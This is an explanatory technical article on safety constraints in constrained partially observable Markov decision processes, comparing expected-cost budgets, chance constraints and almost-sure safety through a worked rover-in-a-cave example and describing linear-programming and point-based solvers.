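# Expected-cost, chance and almost-sure safety constraints in constrained POMDPs

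## Hidden state, beliefs and safety costs

Constrained partially observable Markov decision processes model an agent that makes a series of decisions without seeing the true state of its world, earns reward for its task and must keep some measure of harm within a limit. The harm also depends on the hidden state, so the agent can rarely be sure how much harm an action will do. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover in a cave with two tunnels. Tunnel A promises more reward, but rocks in it may damage the wheels, and the rover has only a noisy sensor. Researchers describe the hidden world in the same way but write the limit on harm as a budget on average cost, a cap on the probability of a violation, or a requirement that violations have probability zero.

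### The underlying model

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent that always knows the current state. The agent picks an action, the world moves to a new state at random, and the agent collects a reward. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action, not on earlier events, which is called the Markov property. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the same except that the agent cannot see the state directly.

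Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out the POMDP for readers in artificial intelligence, drawing on earlier work in operations research. Their opening case is a robot in an office building that sometimes overshoots its turns and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. Such a robot may be almost certain that it stands in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with no way yet to tell which. Formally, a POMDP consists of:

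- finite sets S of states, A of actions and O of observations;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- an observation function Z(s′, a, o), the probability of observation o once action a has led to s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets the weight of later rewards;
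- an initial belief b₀, a probability distribution over the states at the start.

At each step the agent chooses an action, the state changes according to T, and the agent receives an observation drawn according to Z. The designer has to supply the whole model, which is assumed to be complete and correct during planning.

A POMDP does not separate actions that gather information from actions that change the world. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that every action can do both. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions loses time, and a robot that drives into a wall learns that it was in a dead end. A POMDP planner therefore takes a sensor reading when the reading improves later decisions enough to make up for the reward lost by taking it.

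### From history to belief

The agent's evidence at time t is its history hₜ, the sequence of actions taken and observations received so far. The belief bₜ is the probability distribution over hidden states given that history. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′:

b′(s′) = Z(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum is the predicted probability of state s′ after the action, before the observation is taken into account. Multiplying by Z(s′, a, o) shifts probability toward states that make the observation likely, and dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the result sum to one.

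In the cave, the rover starts with a belief of 0.5 that tunnel A is rocky, and its sensor is right 80% of the time. Sensing does not change the tunnel, so the prediction step leaves the belief at 0.5. The total probability of a "rocky" reading is 0.8 × 0.5 from the case where the tunnel is rocky plus 0.2 × 0.5 from the case where it is clear, or 0.5. After a "rocky" reading, the probability that the tunnel is rocky is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. After a "clear" reading, it is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The posterior after a "rocky" reading matches the sensor's accuracy only because the prior was even. If the prior had been 0.1, a "rocky" reading would have raised it to about 0.31.

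Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief a sufficient statistic because, once the agent has computed it properly, further details of past actions and observations give no more information about the current state. A POMDP thus becomes an MDP whose states are beliefs, so planners can reuse much of the theory of MDPs, although the set of states is now continuous and infinite. The belief may not be enough to enforce a safety rule about total cost, however, because two histories can end in the same belief after incurring very different costs, and the rule may require the agent to act differently after each.

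The belief support, the set of states to which the belief gives probability above zero, is a coarser summary of the evidence. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a corridor of four cells with a goal in cell 3, where only the goal looks different. The agent starts with probability one third on each of cells 1, 2 and 4. It tries to move east, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends it west. If it does not see the goal, its belief becomes 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450 over the four cells. A second attempt with the same result gives 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The probability has shifted towards cell 4, but the support is still cells 1, 2 and 4 because moves can fail, so the agent could still be in any of them.

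Likewise, an imperfect sensor in the cave can push the probability of rocks towards zero, but both possibilities stay in the support however many readings the rover takes, because either reading is possible in either kind of tunnel. The rover knows from the start that Tunnel B is clear, so the support for that tunnel has one state. A requirement that harm have probability zero depends only on the support, while a limit on average cost depends on the exact probabilities.

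### Policies, horizons and discounting

A policy specifies what the agent does after every history, either as a single action (a deterministic policy) or as probabilities for choosing among actions (a randomised policy). An ordinary POMDP always has an optimal deterministic policy that depends only on the belief, or on the belief and the number of steps left when the total number of steps is fixed. With a budget on expected cost, there may be no optimal policy of this kind, and the best policy may have to be randomised.

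Comparing policies requires a horizon, the period over which rewards count. With a finite horizon, the agent maximises the expected sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps, and its best action depends on how many steps remain. With an infinite horizon, the usual objective is the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ), where a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ. The weights shrink fast enough to keep the sum finite. Kaelbling and colleagues note that this expected discounted sum equals the expected undiscounted sum for an agent whose run ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. At γ = 0.95, the run lasts 20 steps on average.

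Designers often apply the same discount to costs, which is harder to justify when those costs represent safety. At γ = 0.95, damage that occurs 50 steps from now has about a thirteenth of the weight of the same damage today. Walraven and Spaan (2018), in *Column Generation Algorithms for Constrained POMDPs*, regard discounted resource use as ill-defined in applications such as maintenance, and they plan over a finite horizon without a discount. Isom, Meyn and Braatz (2008), in *Piecewise Linear Dynamic Programming for Constrained POMDPs*, instead consider a discounted life-cycle cost appropriate for bridges and aircraft frames because nobody knows their service life in advance. Interpreting the discount as a probability of stopping at each step partly resolves this disagreement. That interpretation fits a component that might leave service in any year, but not a mission with a fixed number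 of days, where discounting just gives late accidents less weight.

### Costs that the agent may never see

To express harm, a designer adds a cost function C(s, a), which gives the cost of taking action a in hidden state s. Ho and colleagues set it to 10 for driving through rocky terrain and to 0 otherwise. The agent does not know s, so it plans with the average under its belief:

C(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) C(s, a)

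For tunnel A, this average is 5 before any reading, 8 after a "rocky" reading and 2 after a "clear" one. But the realised cost, the cost of a single run, is either 10 or 0, and averaging over the belief hides this difference.

Kaelbling and colleagues note that averaging reward over a belief can seem to reward the agent merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that a belief computed from a correct model gives the true probabilities of the states, so the average is the true expected reward. The same is true of expected cost, provided the model is correct. If the rover's sensor were really right only 60% of the time, the expected cost of tunnel A after a "clear" reading would be 4, but the rover would still plan with 2.

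The agent may not learn the cost of an action even after taking it. In the formal definition, each action incurs a cost, but the policy acts on a history that contains only actions and observations. For the rover to learn that it has damaged a wheel, the designer has to build a damage sensor into the observation function, along with the sensor's error rate. Isom and colleagues describe the same difficulty in structural maintenance, where non-destructive inspection is imperfect and the true damage to a component remains uncertain.

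An agent with a limited cost budget must therefore estimate how much of it has been used. The method in *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (Stocco, Chundi and colleagues, 2024) replans after every step and subtracts the cost of the last action from the remaining budget. It can estimate that cost from its own simulations. An agent that relies on such estimates can calculate that it has budget left when the actual cost of the run already exceeds the whole budget.

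### Why designers keep cost apart from reward

A simpler approach would leave the POMDP as it is and subtract a penalty from the reward, such as w units for each unit of cost. But a hand-picked w can make the rover in the cave ignore its sensor. Suppose tunnel A is worth Δ more reward than tunnel B, which is certain to be clear. The planner then sends the rover into A whenever w × C(b, a) is less than Δ. The sensor reading changes the rover's choice only if w is between Δ/8 and Δ/2. Below that range, the rover enters A even after a "rocky" reading, and above it, the rover stays out even after a "clear" one.

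Suppose the mission's scientists decide that tunnel A is worth five times as much as they thought. The lower threshold rises to 5Δ/8, above every weight in the old middle range, so with any of those weights the rover now drives in after a "rocky" reading, even though the safety requirement hasn't changed. A limit stated in units of cost would have stayed the same.

Poupart, Malhotra and colleagues (2015) note in *Approximate Linear Programming for Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that reward and cost may lie on different scales, which leaves it unclear how to set the weights. Walraven and Spaan add that designers usually don't know in advance which weights would satisfy the constraint and also maximise the reward, and that trying all possible weights is feasible only in small problems. Safety requirements also tend to be stated as limits. Radio spectrum regulators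 cap the rate at which devices may collide, and Isom and colleagues quote "no more than one in a million" as the kind of failure rate that maintainers of structures work to. The designer would have to convert such a limit into a weight before planning begins.

A penalty can still be the right form of objective. Poupart and colleagues show that maximising reward minus weighted costs can give an optimal policy for an expected-cost budget, provided that the planner optimises the weights together with the policy's values. The right weights, called Lagrange multipliers in optimisation theory, depend on the budget and the whole problem, so it is a mistake to fix them before planning.

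### Origins and uses

Constrained MDPs came before constrained POMDPs, and Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) gave them a unified treatment. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller sees the state throughout, and it optimises one objective while keeping the others within bounds. The book applies the theory to flow and service control in a queue.

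Isom and colleagues extended the idea to hidden states in 2008, and both Poupart and colleagues and Walraven and Spaan cite them for the model. A discounted POMDP is equivalent to an MDP with uncountably many states, one for each belief, so Altman's results for countable state sets did not apply directly. Isom and colleagues built on Piunovskiy and Mao's 2000 method for constrained MDPs with uncountably many states, and adapted the standard dynamic programming for POMDPs to track two values, one for the objective and one for the constraint. One of their motivating problems was detecting a change in a stream of data as quickly as possible while limiting the probability of a false alarm, a problem Shiryaev had studied in 1963.

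Isom and colleagues were not the first to put a constraint on a POMDP, and they credit Zhao and Swami (2007), in *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Opportunistic Spectrum Access*, with a constrained framework for sharing radio spectrum. In that setting, a secondary user may transmit on a channel while its primary user is silent. The hidden state is whether the primary user is active, the observations are partial measurements of the spectrum, the reward is the number of bits delivered, and the constraint limits the probability of a collision. *Joint Design and Separation Principle for Opportunistic Spectrum Access* treats the case of measurements with errors and explicitly formulates it as a constrained POMDP.

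Later uses include rover navigation and spoken dialogue systems. Poupart and colleagues describe the dialogue problem as minimising the number of turns while keeping the probability of a completed booking above a threshold. Stocco and colleagues test their planner on underground carbon dioxide storage, following an earlier constrained version of the problem that replaces the original POMDP's reward penalty for leaks with a limit. Walraven and Spaan list advertising budgets and electric vehicle charging, where the cost is money or power. An advertiser can check its spending in an account, but a radio that has misjudged a channel, or a rover that has misjudged a tunnel, may have no record of the cost it incurred.

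## Three ways to state a safety constraint, worked on one example

A rover with no damage sensor cannot measure its damage as it drives, so its designer has to find in advance a policy whose modeled damage stays within the limit. The three forms of limit lead to different driving in the same cave.

### The definitions

Under each constraint, the planner still searches for the policy π with the highest expected reward, as in an ordinary POMDP, but only among policies that satisfy the constraint.

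An expected-cost budget, the constraint of the C-POMDP, has the form

E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) | π, b₀ ] ≤ c

where c is the budget and b₀ the initial belief. There may be several cost functions, each with its own budget. Ho and colleagues require costs to be zero or positive, while Poupart and colleagues let them take either sign. Several of the inequalities below hold only for non-negative costs.

For a chance constraint, the designer names a set F of unsafe states and a cap Δ:

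P( sₜ ∈ F for some t ≤ H | π, b₀ ) ≤ Δ

Here H is the length of the mission, which may be infinite. The left-hand side is the execution risk from the initial belief. *RAO* (Santana, Thiebaux and Williams, 2016) systematically derives this risk for POMDPs. A variant caps the probability that a run's realised cost exceeds a threshold k. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) studies the corresponding constraint on payoff, which must reach a given floor with at least a given probability.

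Almost-sure safety sets the cap to zero:

P( sₜ ∈ F for some t | π, b₀ ) = 0

A rover that stays parked satisfies this condition, so planners often add a goal. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) defines a winning policy as one that reaches the states to avoid with probability zero and the goal states with probability one.

The averages and probabilities in these formulas are taken over everything random in the model, including the terrain, the sensor's errors, the outcomes of actions and any random draws by the policy. The constraints therefore apply across all missions that could start from b₀ and set no separate limit on what happens after a particular sensor reading. Applying a constraint anew at every history is a different formulation.

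A chance constraint on the whole run is also much stricter than the same limit applied to each step. If the probability of being in an unsafe state is at most 0.001 at every step, the probability of at least one violation in 50 steps can be as high as 0.05. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations for agents that learn policies from experience, and three of them apply a limit at each step. A designer who states a failure rate therefore needs to say whether it is per step or per mission.

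### The tunnel problem

In the cave example from Ho and colleagues, there is a 50% chance of rocks in tunnel A, the damage cost is 10, and the sensor is right 80% of the time. Suppose that getting through tunnel A earns a reward of 10 and getting through tunnel B earns 4. The rover takes one free sensor reading and picks a tunnel, and then the mission ends. There is no discounting.

Both readings are equally likely. If the rover enters A only after a "clear" reading, half of its missions earn 10 and the other half earn 4, which averages to 7. Damage then requires a "clear" reading and rocks in spite of it, which has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the expected cost is 1. The same arithmetic for the two policies that ignore the sensor gives this comparison:

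| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost | Probability of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A only after a "clear" reading | 7 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Always A | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |

Randomised policies fill in the gaps. Let p be the probability that the rover enters A after a "clear" reading, and q the probability that it does so after a "rocky" one. Then

reward = 4 + 3p + 3q,  cost = p + 4q,  risk = 0.1p + 0.4q

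Raising p from 0 to 1 adds 3 to the reward for an expected cost of 1. Raising q from 0 to 1 adds the same reward for an expected cost of 4. Under any of the constraints, the best policy therefore sets p as high as allowed before raising q. The results are below, and the last column shows the best reward for a rover that could see the rocks.

| Constraint | Enters A after "clear" | Enters A after "rocky" | Expected reward | Reward with the rocks visible |
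|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 5 | always | always | 10 | 10 |
| Expected cost at most 2 | always | 1 time in 4 | 7.75 | 8.2 |
| Probability of damage at most 0.1 | always | never | 7 | 7.6 |
| Probability of damage at most 0.05 | 1 time in 2 | never | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| Probability of damage zero | never | never | 4 | 7 |

Ho and colleagues use a budget of 5, which is exactly the expected cost of always choosing A, so the rover can ignore its sensor and still comply.

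With a budget of 2, entering A after every "clear" reading uses 1, and the remaining 1 allows the rover to enter after a "rocky" reading with probability one quarter. No deterministic policy within this budget earns more than 7. A fixed penalty on cost could not produce this mixture by itself either. With these rewards, the rover stops entering A after a "rocky" reading when the penalty rises above 0.75 per unit of cost, and at exactly 0.75 every q is equally good. The correct Lagrange multiplier is 0.75, but the planner still needs the budget to set q to one quarter.

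Chance constraints call for randomisation too. At Δ = 0.05, entering A after every "clear" reading is too risky, so the best deterministic policy takes tunnel B and earns 4, while the randomised policy earns 5.5 on average. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that the loss from using only deterministic policies can be arbitrarily large. If tunnel A were worth 1,000, the randomised policy would earn 253 on average and the best deterministic one would still earn 4.

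Khonji, Jasour and Williams, in *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP*, nevertheless look for deterministic policies because, they argue, users of safety-critical systems rarely trust random decisions. The tunnel problem partly supports this distrust. Randomizing doesn't make any entry into tunnel A safer, since a rover that goes in after a "clear" reading meets rocks with probability 0.2 whatever Δ is. The policy lowers its overall risk to 0.05 by sending the rover in half as often. An operator running a single mission may find it odd that a coin flip determines whether the mission carries a 20% risk or none.

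Under the zero-risk requirement, a more accurate sensor doesn't help unless it is perfect. With a sensor that is right 99.9% of the time, entering A after a "clear" reading has an overall risk of 0.0005. This policy would satisfy a risk cap of one in a thousand and earn 7, but the best zero-risk policy would still earn 4.

The last column of the table also shows that hiding the state reduces the rover's reward most under the strictest constraint. The rover loses nothing at a budget of 5, 0.45 at a budget of 2, and 3 when damage must have probability zero. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) reports a similar comparison for an agent in a grid with unsafe cells and noisy observations. With expected cost limited to about 0.692, a nearly optimal policy earned a reward of 3.426. Without that limit, the reward rose to 3.898 and the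 expected cost to 1.302. An agent that could see its state earned 4.162 within the original limit, so hiding the state reduced the reward more than the constraint did in that grid.

### When the cost can occur only once

In the tunnel problem a budget of 1 gives the same policy as a cap of Δ = 0.1, and a budget of 0.5 the same as Δ = 0.05, because the expected cost is always ten times the risk. This holds whenever a run can incur a fixed cost K at most once and there is no discount:

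expected cost = K × P(violation)

A budget c is then a chance constraint with Δ = c/K. Poupart and colleagues describe the case K = 1. They assign a cost of 1 to undesirable states and 0 to all others, and note that the expected cost equals the probability of reaching an undesirable state if the discount factor is 1 and the process stops at the first such state.

Khonji and colleagues turn this into a general reduction from CC-POMDPs to C-POMDPs, so any solver for expected-cost constraints also solves problems with chance constraints. Their definition includes the stopping condition, because an agent in a risky state can take no further action. That suits a crashed aircraft better than a rover, which may keep driving with a bent wheel. If the run continues, the designer can add a flag to the hidden state that records whether a violation has happened, and assign a cost only to the first one.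 The rover doesn't have to observe the flag, since the planner computes the expected cost from the model. Khonji and colleagues regard the C-POMDP as the more general model, and its costs can indeed vary in size and recur.

### When the cost can recur

Suppose instead that the rocks in tunnel A lie in ten patches, and that each patch costs 1. A rocky tunnel still costs 10 in total, so nothing changes for a budget on expected cost. But the expected number of violations is no longer the probability of a violation. If N is the number of violations in a run, then

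E[N] = P(N ≥ 1) × E[N | N ≥ 1] ≥ P(N ≥ 1)

because a run with any violations has at least one. Wachi and colleagues reach the same inequality by summing the probabilities of a violation at each step, a step known as Boole's inequality or the union bound. They work with fully observed MDPs, but the inequality concerns only the distribution of runs and holds whatever the agent can see.

A budget of Δ on the undiscounted expected count therefore guarantees a chance constraint of Δ. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation because it also excludes some policies that satisfy the chance constraint. The factor E[N | N ≥ 1], which is 10 in the ten-patch tunnel, measures how conservative it is. If a designer wants the probability of damage to be at most 0.1 but limits the expected count to 0.1 instead, the rover enters A after only one in ten "clear" readings. Its probability of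 damage is then 0.01, and its reward is 4.3 instead of the 7 possible under the chance constraint. The loss is small when violations are brief and isolated, and large when an agent that enters an unsafe region tends to stay there.

A constraint on expected cost can bound the probability of failure if designers choose a suitable cost function, as they usually can. If each visit to an unsafe state has a cost of 1 and costs are not discounted, a limit on expected cost is also a strict upper bound on the probability of failure, although often a more conservative one than necessary. If only the first visit has a cost, the expected cost equals the probability of failure. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014), which presents a planner with chance constraints, argues that constrained MDPs cannot guarantee a strict upper bound on this probability because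 they can only bound expected costs. That objection is fair for an arbitrary cost function, but not for these two.

Some approximations err in the other direction. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) considers agents that do not know the transition probabilities, and so have no straightforward way to optimise a policy under a chance constraint. It replaces the chance constraint with a constraint on safety averaged over time, written as a cumulative cost that standard learning algorithms can handle. Every policy that satisfies the chance constraint also satisfies the averaged one, but some policies satisfy only the average. For example, a policy can be safe in 95% of all steps and still have five unsafe steps in every run of 100. *Safe Policies* therefore tightens the averaged constraint enough to restore the original guarantee up to a horizon that the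 designer picks.

### What discounting does to the guarantee

Designers of C-POMDPs usually discount costs, and then the link between the budget and the probability of a violation weakens with every step. Let Uₜ be 1 if the agent is in an unsafe state at step t and 0 otherwise, and let c be a budget on the expected discounted sum of these costs. Then

P(violation by step H) ≤ E[ Σₜ Uₜ ] ≤ γ⁻ᴴ E[ Σₜ γᵗ Uₜ ] ≤ c / γᴴ

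where the sums run from step 0 to step H. The first inequality is the union bound. The second holds because γᵗ is at least γᴴ for every step up to H, and the third applies the budget. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this chain in a proof about policies that they train for a humanoid robot and a small drone.

At γ = 0.95, a budget of 0.05 limits the probability of a violation to about 8% by step 10, 14% by step 20 and 65% by step 50. A policy can reach the 65% limit. If it has a 65% chance of a single violation at step 50 and is otherwise safe, its expected discounted cost is 0.65 × 0.077, or 0.05, which is within the budget. A policy that is certain to commit a single violation at step 59 or later is also within the budget.

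The same budget does have an exact meaning if the discount factor γ is the probability that the mission continues after each step. The discounted cost of a one-off violation is then the probability that it happens before the mission ends. At γ = 0.95, only 7.7% of missions reach step 50, so a violation in 65% of those is a violation in 5% of all missions.

To keep the probability of a violation below Δ for H steps under a discount, the designer can set the budget to Δγᴴ. For a 5% risk over 50 steps this is 0.0038, a thirteenth of the undiscounted figure. The smaller budget causes excessive caution at the start, because the probability of a violation in the first step must stay below 0.38%. Mestres and colleagues derive an equivalent correction. Even without it, their formula removes much of the error, because it spreads the permitted risk evenly over the steps and discounts it along with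 the costs. For the same 5% risk, 50 steps and discount, it limits the probability of a violation to about 24% instead of 65%. In their experiments they still preferred a discount factor below 1, together with a smoothed cost that rises near the edge of the safe set, because the two gave better results.

### How large a realised cost can be

For costs that are never negative, an expected-cost budget also limits how often large realised costs can occur. If X is the realised cost of a run, Markov's inequality states that

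P(X ≥ k) ≤ c / k

If X reached k more often than this, those runs alone would push the average above c. For the tunnel with a budget of 2, the inequality limits the probability of a realised cost of 10 to at most 0.2, and the best policy under that budget has a probability of exactly 0.2. A designer who wants at most a 5% chance of a cost of k or more can therefore set the budget to 0.05k.

The inequality gives no useful limit on how often a run exceeds the budget, because c/k is 1 when k equals c. A policy with a cost of 5.05 in 99% of runs and 0 in the rest meets an expected-cost budget of 5.

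A budget also cannot distinguish a certain cost of 1 from a 1% chance of a cost of 100, since both average 1. The difference may well not matter if the cost is minutes of delay, but it probably does if 100 stands for the loss of the vehicle. A cap of 0.5% on the probability that the realised cost exceeds 10 rules out the gamble and allows the certain cost. A chance constraint that counts any cost as a violation, with Δ = 0.01, allows the gamble and rules out the certain cost, because the gamble violates it in only one run in a hundred and the certain cost violates it in every run. So switching from a budget to a chance constraint protects against rare disasters only if the designer includes disasters, but not every small harm, in the unsafe set.

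Chatterjee and colleagues make the same complaint about expected reward. A policy with a 1% chance of a payoff of 10,000 averages 100, so it ranks above a policy with a 99% chance of a payoff of 100, which averages 99. They consider the second policy preferable in many settings.

A small example in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how much costs can vary between runs when the budget limits only their expected value. At each step the agent either goes left, for one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or goes right and stops. If total damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every run has a damage of exactly 5. Under a budget of 5 on expected damage, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Its average reward and average damage are also 5, but a sixth of its runs have no damage, about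 a third have more than 5, and about a sixth have 10 or more. The first policy also meets this budget and has the same average reward, so the extra variation brings no benefit, but the budget doesn't penalise it.

### The limit of zero risk

The differences between the constraints disappear when the limit is zero. A non-negative cost with an average of zero must be zero in every run, apart from a set of runs with probability zero. Discounting doesn't affect this, since every weight γᵗ is positive. A budget of c = 0 is therefore equivalent to almost-sure safety, provided every unsafe state has a positive cost and every safe state has none.

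This equivalence needs an exact zero, but numerical solvers accept small errors. With γ = 0.95 and a tolerance of one in a million, a solver counts a violation that is certain to happen at step 270 as zero cost. This is one practical reason to treat almost-sure safety as a question about which states are possible, rather than as a very small cost budget.

*Revelations* (2024) proves a result for problems where the only requirement is to stay out of unsafe states. If for every cap Δ above zero, however small, there is a policy that meets it, then there is also a policy with a risk of exactly zero.

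The result fails once the agent must also reach a goal. Suppose exactly one of two tunnels is rocky, and the rover may take as many independent readings as it likes before it chooses. It can bring its probability of getting through undamaged as close to 1 as it wants, but never to 1. If it only had to avoid damage, it could wait outside forever. *Revelations* notes that an algorithm can decide whether some policy reaches a goal with probability 1, although this may take exponential time, but that no algorithm can decide in every case whether policies exist that reach it with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

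### Why not bound the actual cost?

Poupart and colleagues acknowledge that the actual cost of a run in a C-POMDP may exceed the bound, but they advise against bounding actual costs instead. Such a bound requires a probability of zero that the cost exceeds the limit. In a stochastic world, this often leaves no policy, or only conservative ones that perform badly most of the time. For example, a robot crash can rarely be ruled out completely.

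The tunnel problem supports them for any limit on actual damage below 10, because the rover then has to take tunnel B on every mission, even when tunnel A is clear. If tunnel B were blocked and the rover had to get through the cave, no policy would satisfy the limit. Ho and colleagues likewise think that worst-case constraints can be overly conservative for agents that are uncertain about the state. Wachi and colleagues similarly observe that, in reinforcement learning generally, almost-sure constraints usually bring more safety and less reward.

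Still, the argument supports tolerating rare violations more than it supports averaging costs. It doesn't justify treating a 1% chance of a cost of 100 as equivalent to a certain cost of 1. Poupart and colleagues suggest that bounding the probability of undesirable states is more practical. This is a chance constraint, which they express as an expected cost using the one-off charge.

Whether a bound on actual cost is feasible also depends on what the agent can do when its allowance runs low. In the left-or-right example, damage builds up one unit at a time and the agent can stop, so the strict limit does not lower its average reward. Khonji and colleagues mention an underwater glider that can float to the surface for extraction at any time. Battery and fuel limits often work this way too, if the agent keeps enough in reserve to get home.

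*Saute RL* (2022), which tests its method on a simulated pendulum and a robot arm among other tasks, defines an MDP whose cost limit must hold with probability one. The policy depends on both the state and the remaining safety budget, and any run that exceeds the budget incurs an infinite penalty. An optimal policy with a finite penalised cost therefore respects the limit almost surely. In practice the method uses a large finite penalty, which usually comes close to this guarantee but may fail in particular settings. For POMDPs, *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* maximises the expected payoff under constraints that "must hold always, not just on average".

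The reason Poupart and colleagues give is thus sound for sudden harms that the agent cannot rule out, but much weaker for costs that build up gradually and that the agent can observe. Hidden costs are more like sudden harms. Suppose the rover has no damage sensor, has crossed tunnel A after a "clear" reading, and comes to another tunnel that might be rocky. Its expected damage so far is 2, but under a limit of 10 on actual damage it has to plan as though it had already incurred the full 10, and turn back.

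## Solving for an expected-cost budget offline

The tunnel problem is small enough to solve by hand because the rover makes one choice after one reading. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the designer of a longer mission needs an algorithm. An offline solver computes a complete policy before the agent acts. Most offline solvers for expected-cost budgets use linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints and can be done with fast standard software.

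### A linear program over beliefs

A C-POMDP becomes a constrained MDP if every belief counts as a state. The probability of moving from belief b to belief b′ after action a is then the total probability of the observations that lead from one to the other by Bayes' rule. Poupart and colleagues show that if the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs, a linear program finds an optimal policy. Its variables y(b, a) are discounted occupancy frequencies. Each one is the expected number of times that the agent takes action a at belief b, where a visit at time t counts as γᵗ of a visit. The solver maximises

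Σ y(b, a) R(b, a)

subject to

Σₐ y(b′, a) = δ(b′, b₀) + γ Σ y(b, a) P(b′ | b, a) for every belief b′

Σ y(b, a) C(b, a) ≤ c

y(b, a) ≥ 0

Sums without an index run over all beliefs and actions, and δ(b′, b₀) is 1 for the initial belief and 0 for every other. The first constraint balances arrivals and departures, so that the agent acts at a belief exactly as often as it gets there. The second is the budget. The policy follows by division:

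π(a | b) = y(b, a) / Σₐ′ y(b, a′)

In the tunnel problem, the rover's belief that there are rocks is 0.8 after the reading in half of its missions and 0.2 in the other half. Under a budget of 2, the program sets y(0.2, A) = 0.5, y(0.8, A) = 0.125 and y(0.8, B) = 0.375. The expected cost is 0.5 × 2 + 0.125 × 8 = 2. Dividing y(0.8, A) by the 0.5 probability of a "rocky" reading gives 0.25, so the rover enters tunnel A after one in four such readings, as in the earlier table.

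Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual minimises

V(b₀) + c z

subject to z ≥ 0 and, for every belief b and action a,

V(b) ≥ R(b, a) − z C(b, a) + γ Σ P(b′ | b, a) V(b′)

The variable z is the Lagrange multiplier, and V is the value function of an ordinary POMDP whose reward is R − zC. For the tunnel, z is 0.75. With this z, the best choice is worth 8.5 after a "clear" reading and 4 after a "rocky" one, so V(b₀) is 6.25. Adding 2 × 0.75 gives 7.75, the reward of the best policy. The value of z alone doesn't determine the choice after a "rocky" reading, but the occupancy frequencies do.

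### Why the best policy may need a random draw

As in the tunnel, a budget usually falls between the costs of two deterministic policies, and only a mixture uses all of it. Altman showed that a constrained MDP with finitely many states has an optimal policy with no more randomisations than budgets, where choosing randomly between two actions in one state counts as one randomisation. The rover has one budget and randomises at one belief.

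A C-POMDP may need a randomised policy even if it has infinitely many reachable beliefs. Feinberg and Piunovskiy proved in 2002 that deterministic policies are sufficient in constrained MDPs with uncountably many states, provided that the initial distribution and every transition distribution assign zero probability to every individual point. *Point-Based Value Iteration for Constrained POMDPs* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2011) showed that this result does not carry over to C-POMDPs. A C-POMDP starts from one known belief, and an action can lead to at most one new belief per observation, so individual beliefs have positive probability.

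They also give a counterexample with infinitely many reachable beliefs. An agent starts in a good state and may act once. Acting costs 1 and earns a reward of 1 if the state is still good. At each step that the agent waits, a good state has a 10% chance of turning worthless, and the agent observes nothing informative. The discount factor is 0.9 and the budget is 0.95. Acting immediately would exceed the budget, so the best deterministic policy waits one step, which lowers the discounted cost to 0.9 and the expected discounted reward to 0.81. A policy that acts immediately with probability 0.95, and otherwise never acts, earns 0.95 in expectation.

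### Exact methods

The occupancy program needs a finite list of reachable beliefs, which most problems don't have. Isom and colleagues use a dynamic programming method that doesn't need the list. A standard POMDP solver represents each plan as a vector that gives the plan's expected total reward from each hidden state. The plan's value at a belief is the average of those entries, weighted by the belief. Isom and colleagues pair each reward vector with a cost vector. The solver builds longer plans from shorter ones and prunes those that are not the best choice at any belief.

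Kim and colleagues find two faults in the pruning. It compares only single plans, although a mixture of plans may be better than any one of them. It also discards any plan whose own cost exceeds the budget, even though a plan used only after a rare observation would add little to the average cost. Their corrected test requires a quadratic program that they describe as of theoretical interest only. On Isom and colleagues' problem of detecting a change with few false alarms, the original test allowed six steps of planning and the corrected test allowed five.

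### Point-based value iteration with an admissible cost

Point-based solvers for ordinary POMDPs save work by improving the policy only at a sample of reachable beliefs. Kim and colleagues adapted the idea to budgets in an algorithm known as CPBVI. With a budget, the right plan at a belief also depends on how much cost the agent may still incur, so CPBVI samples pairs of a belief b and an admissible cost d. The admissible cost starts at the budget and changes after every action:

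d′ = (d − C(b, a)) / γ

Dividing the remaining budget by γ expresses it in the units of the next step. The formula subtracts the expected cost under the belief because policies in a C-POMDP do not respond to realised costs.

For each pair of belief and admissible cost d, a small linear program finds the mixture of plans with the highest reward among those with an expected cost of at most d. With one budget, the mixture needs at most two plans, so the solver stores at most two per pair. During the mission, the agent solves the same program at its current belief and admissible cost, draws one plan from the mixture and takes that plan's first action. It also resets d to that plan's expected cost. Drawing the higher-cost plan therefore raises d for the rest of the run and drawing the lower-cost plan reduces it, with no change on average.

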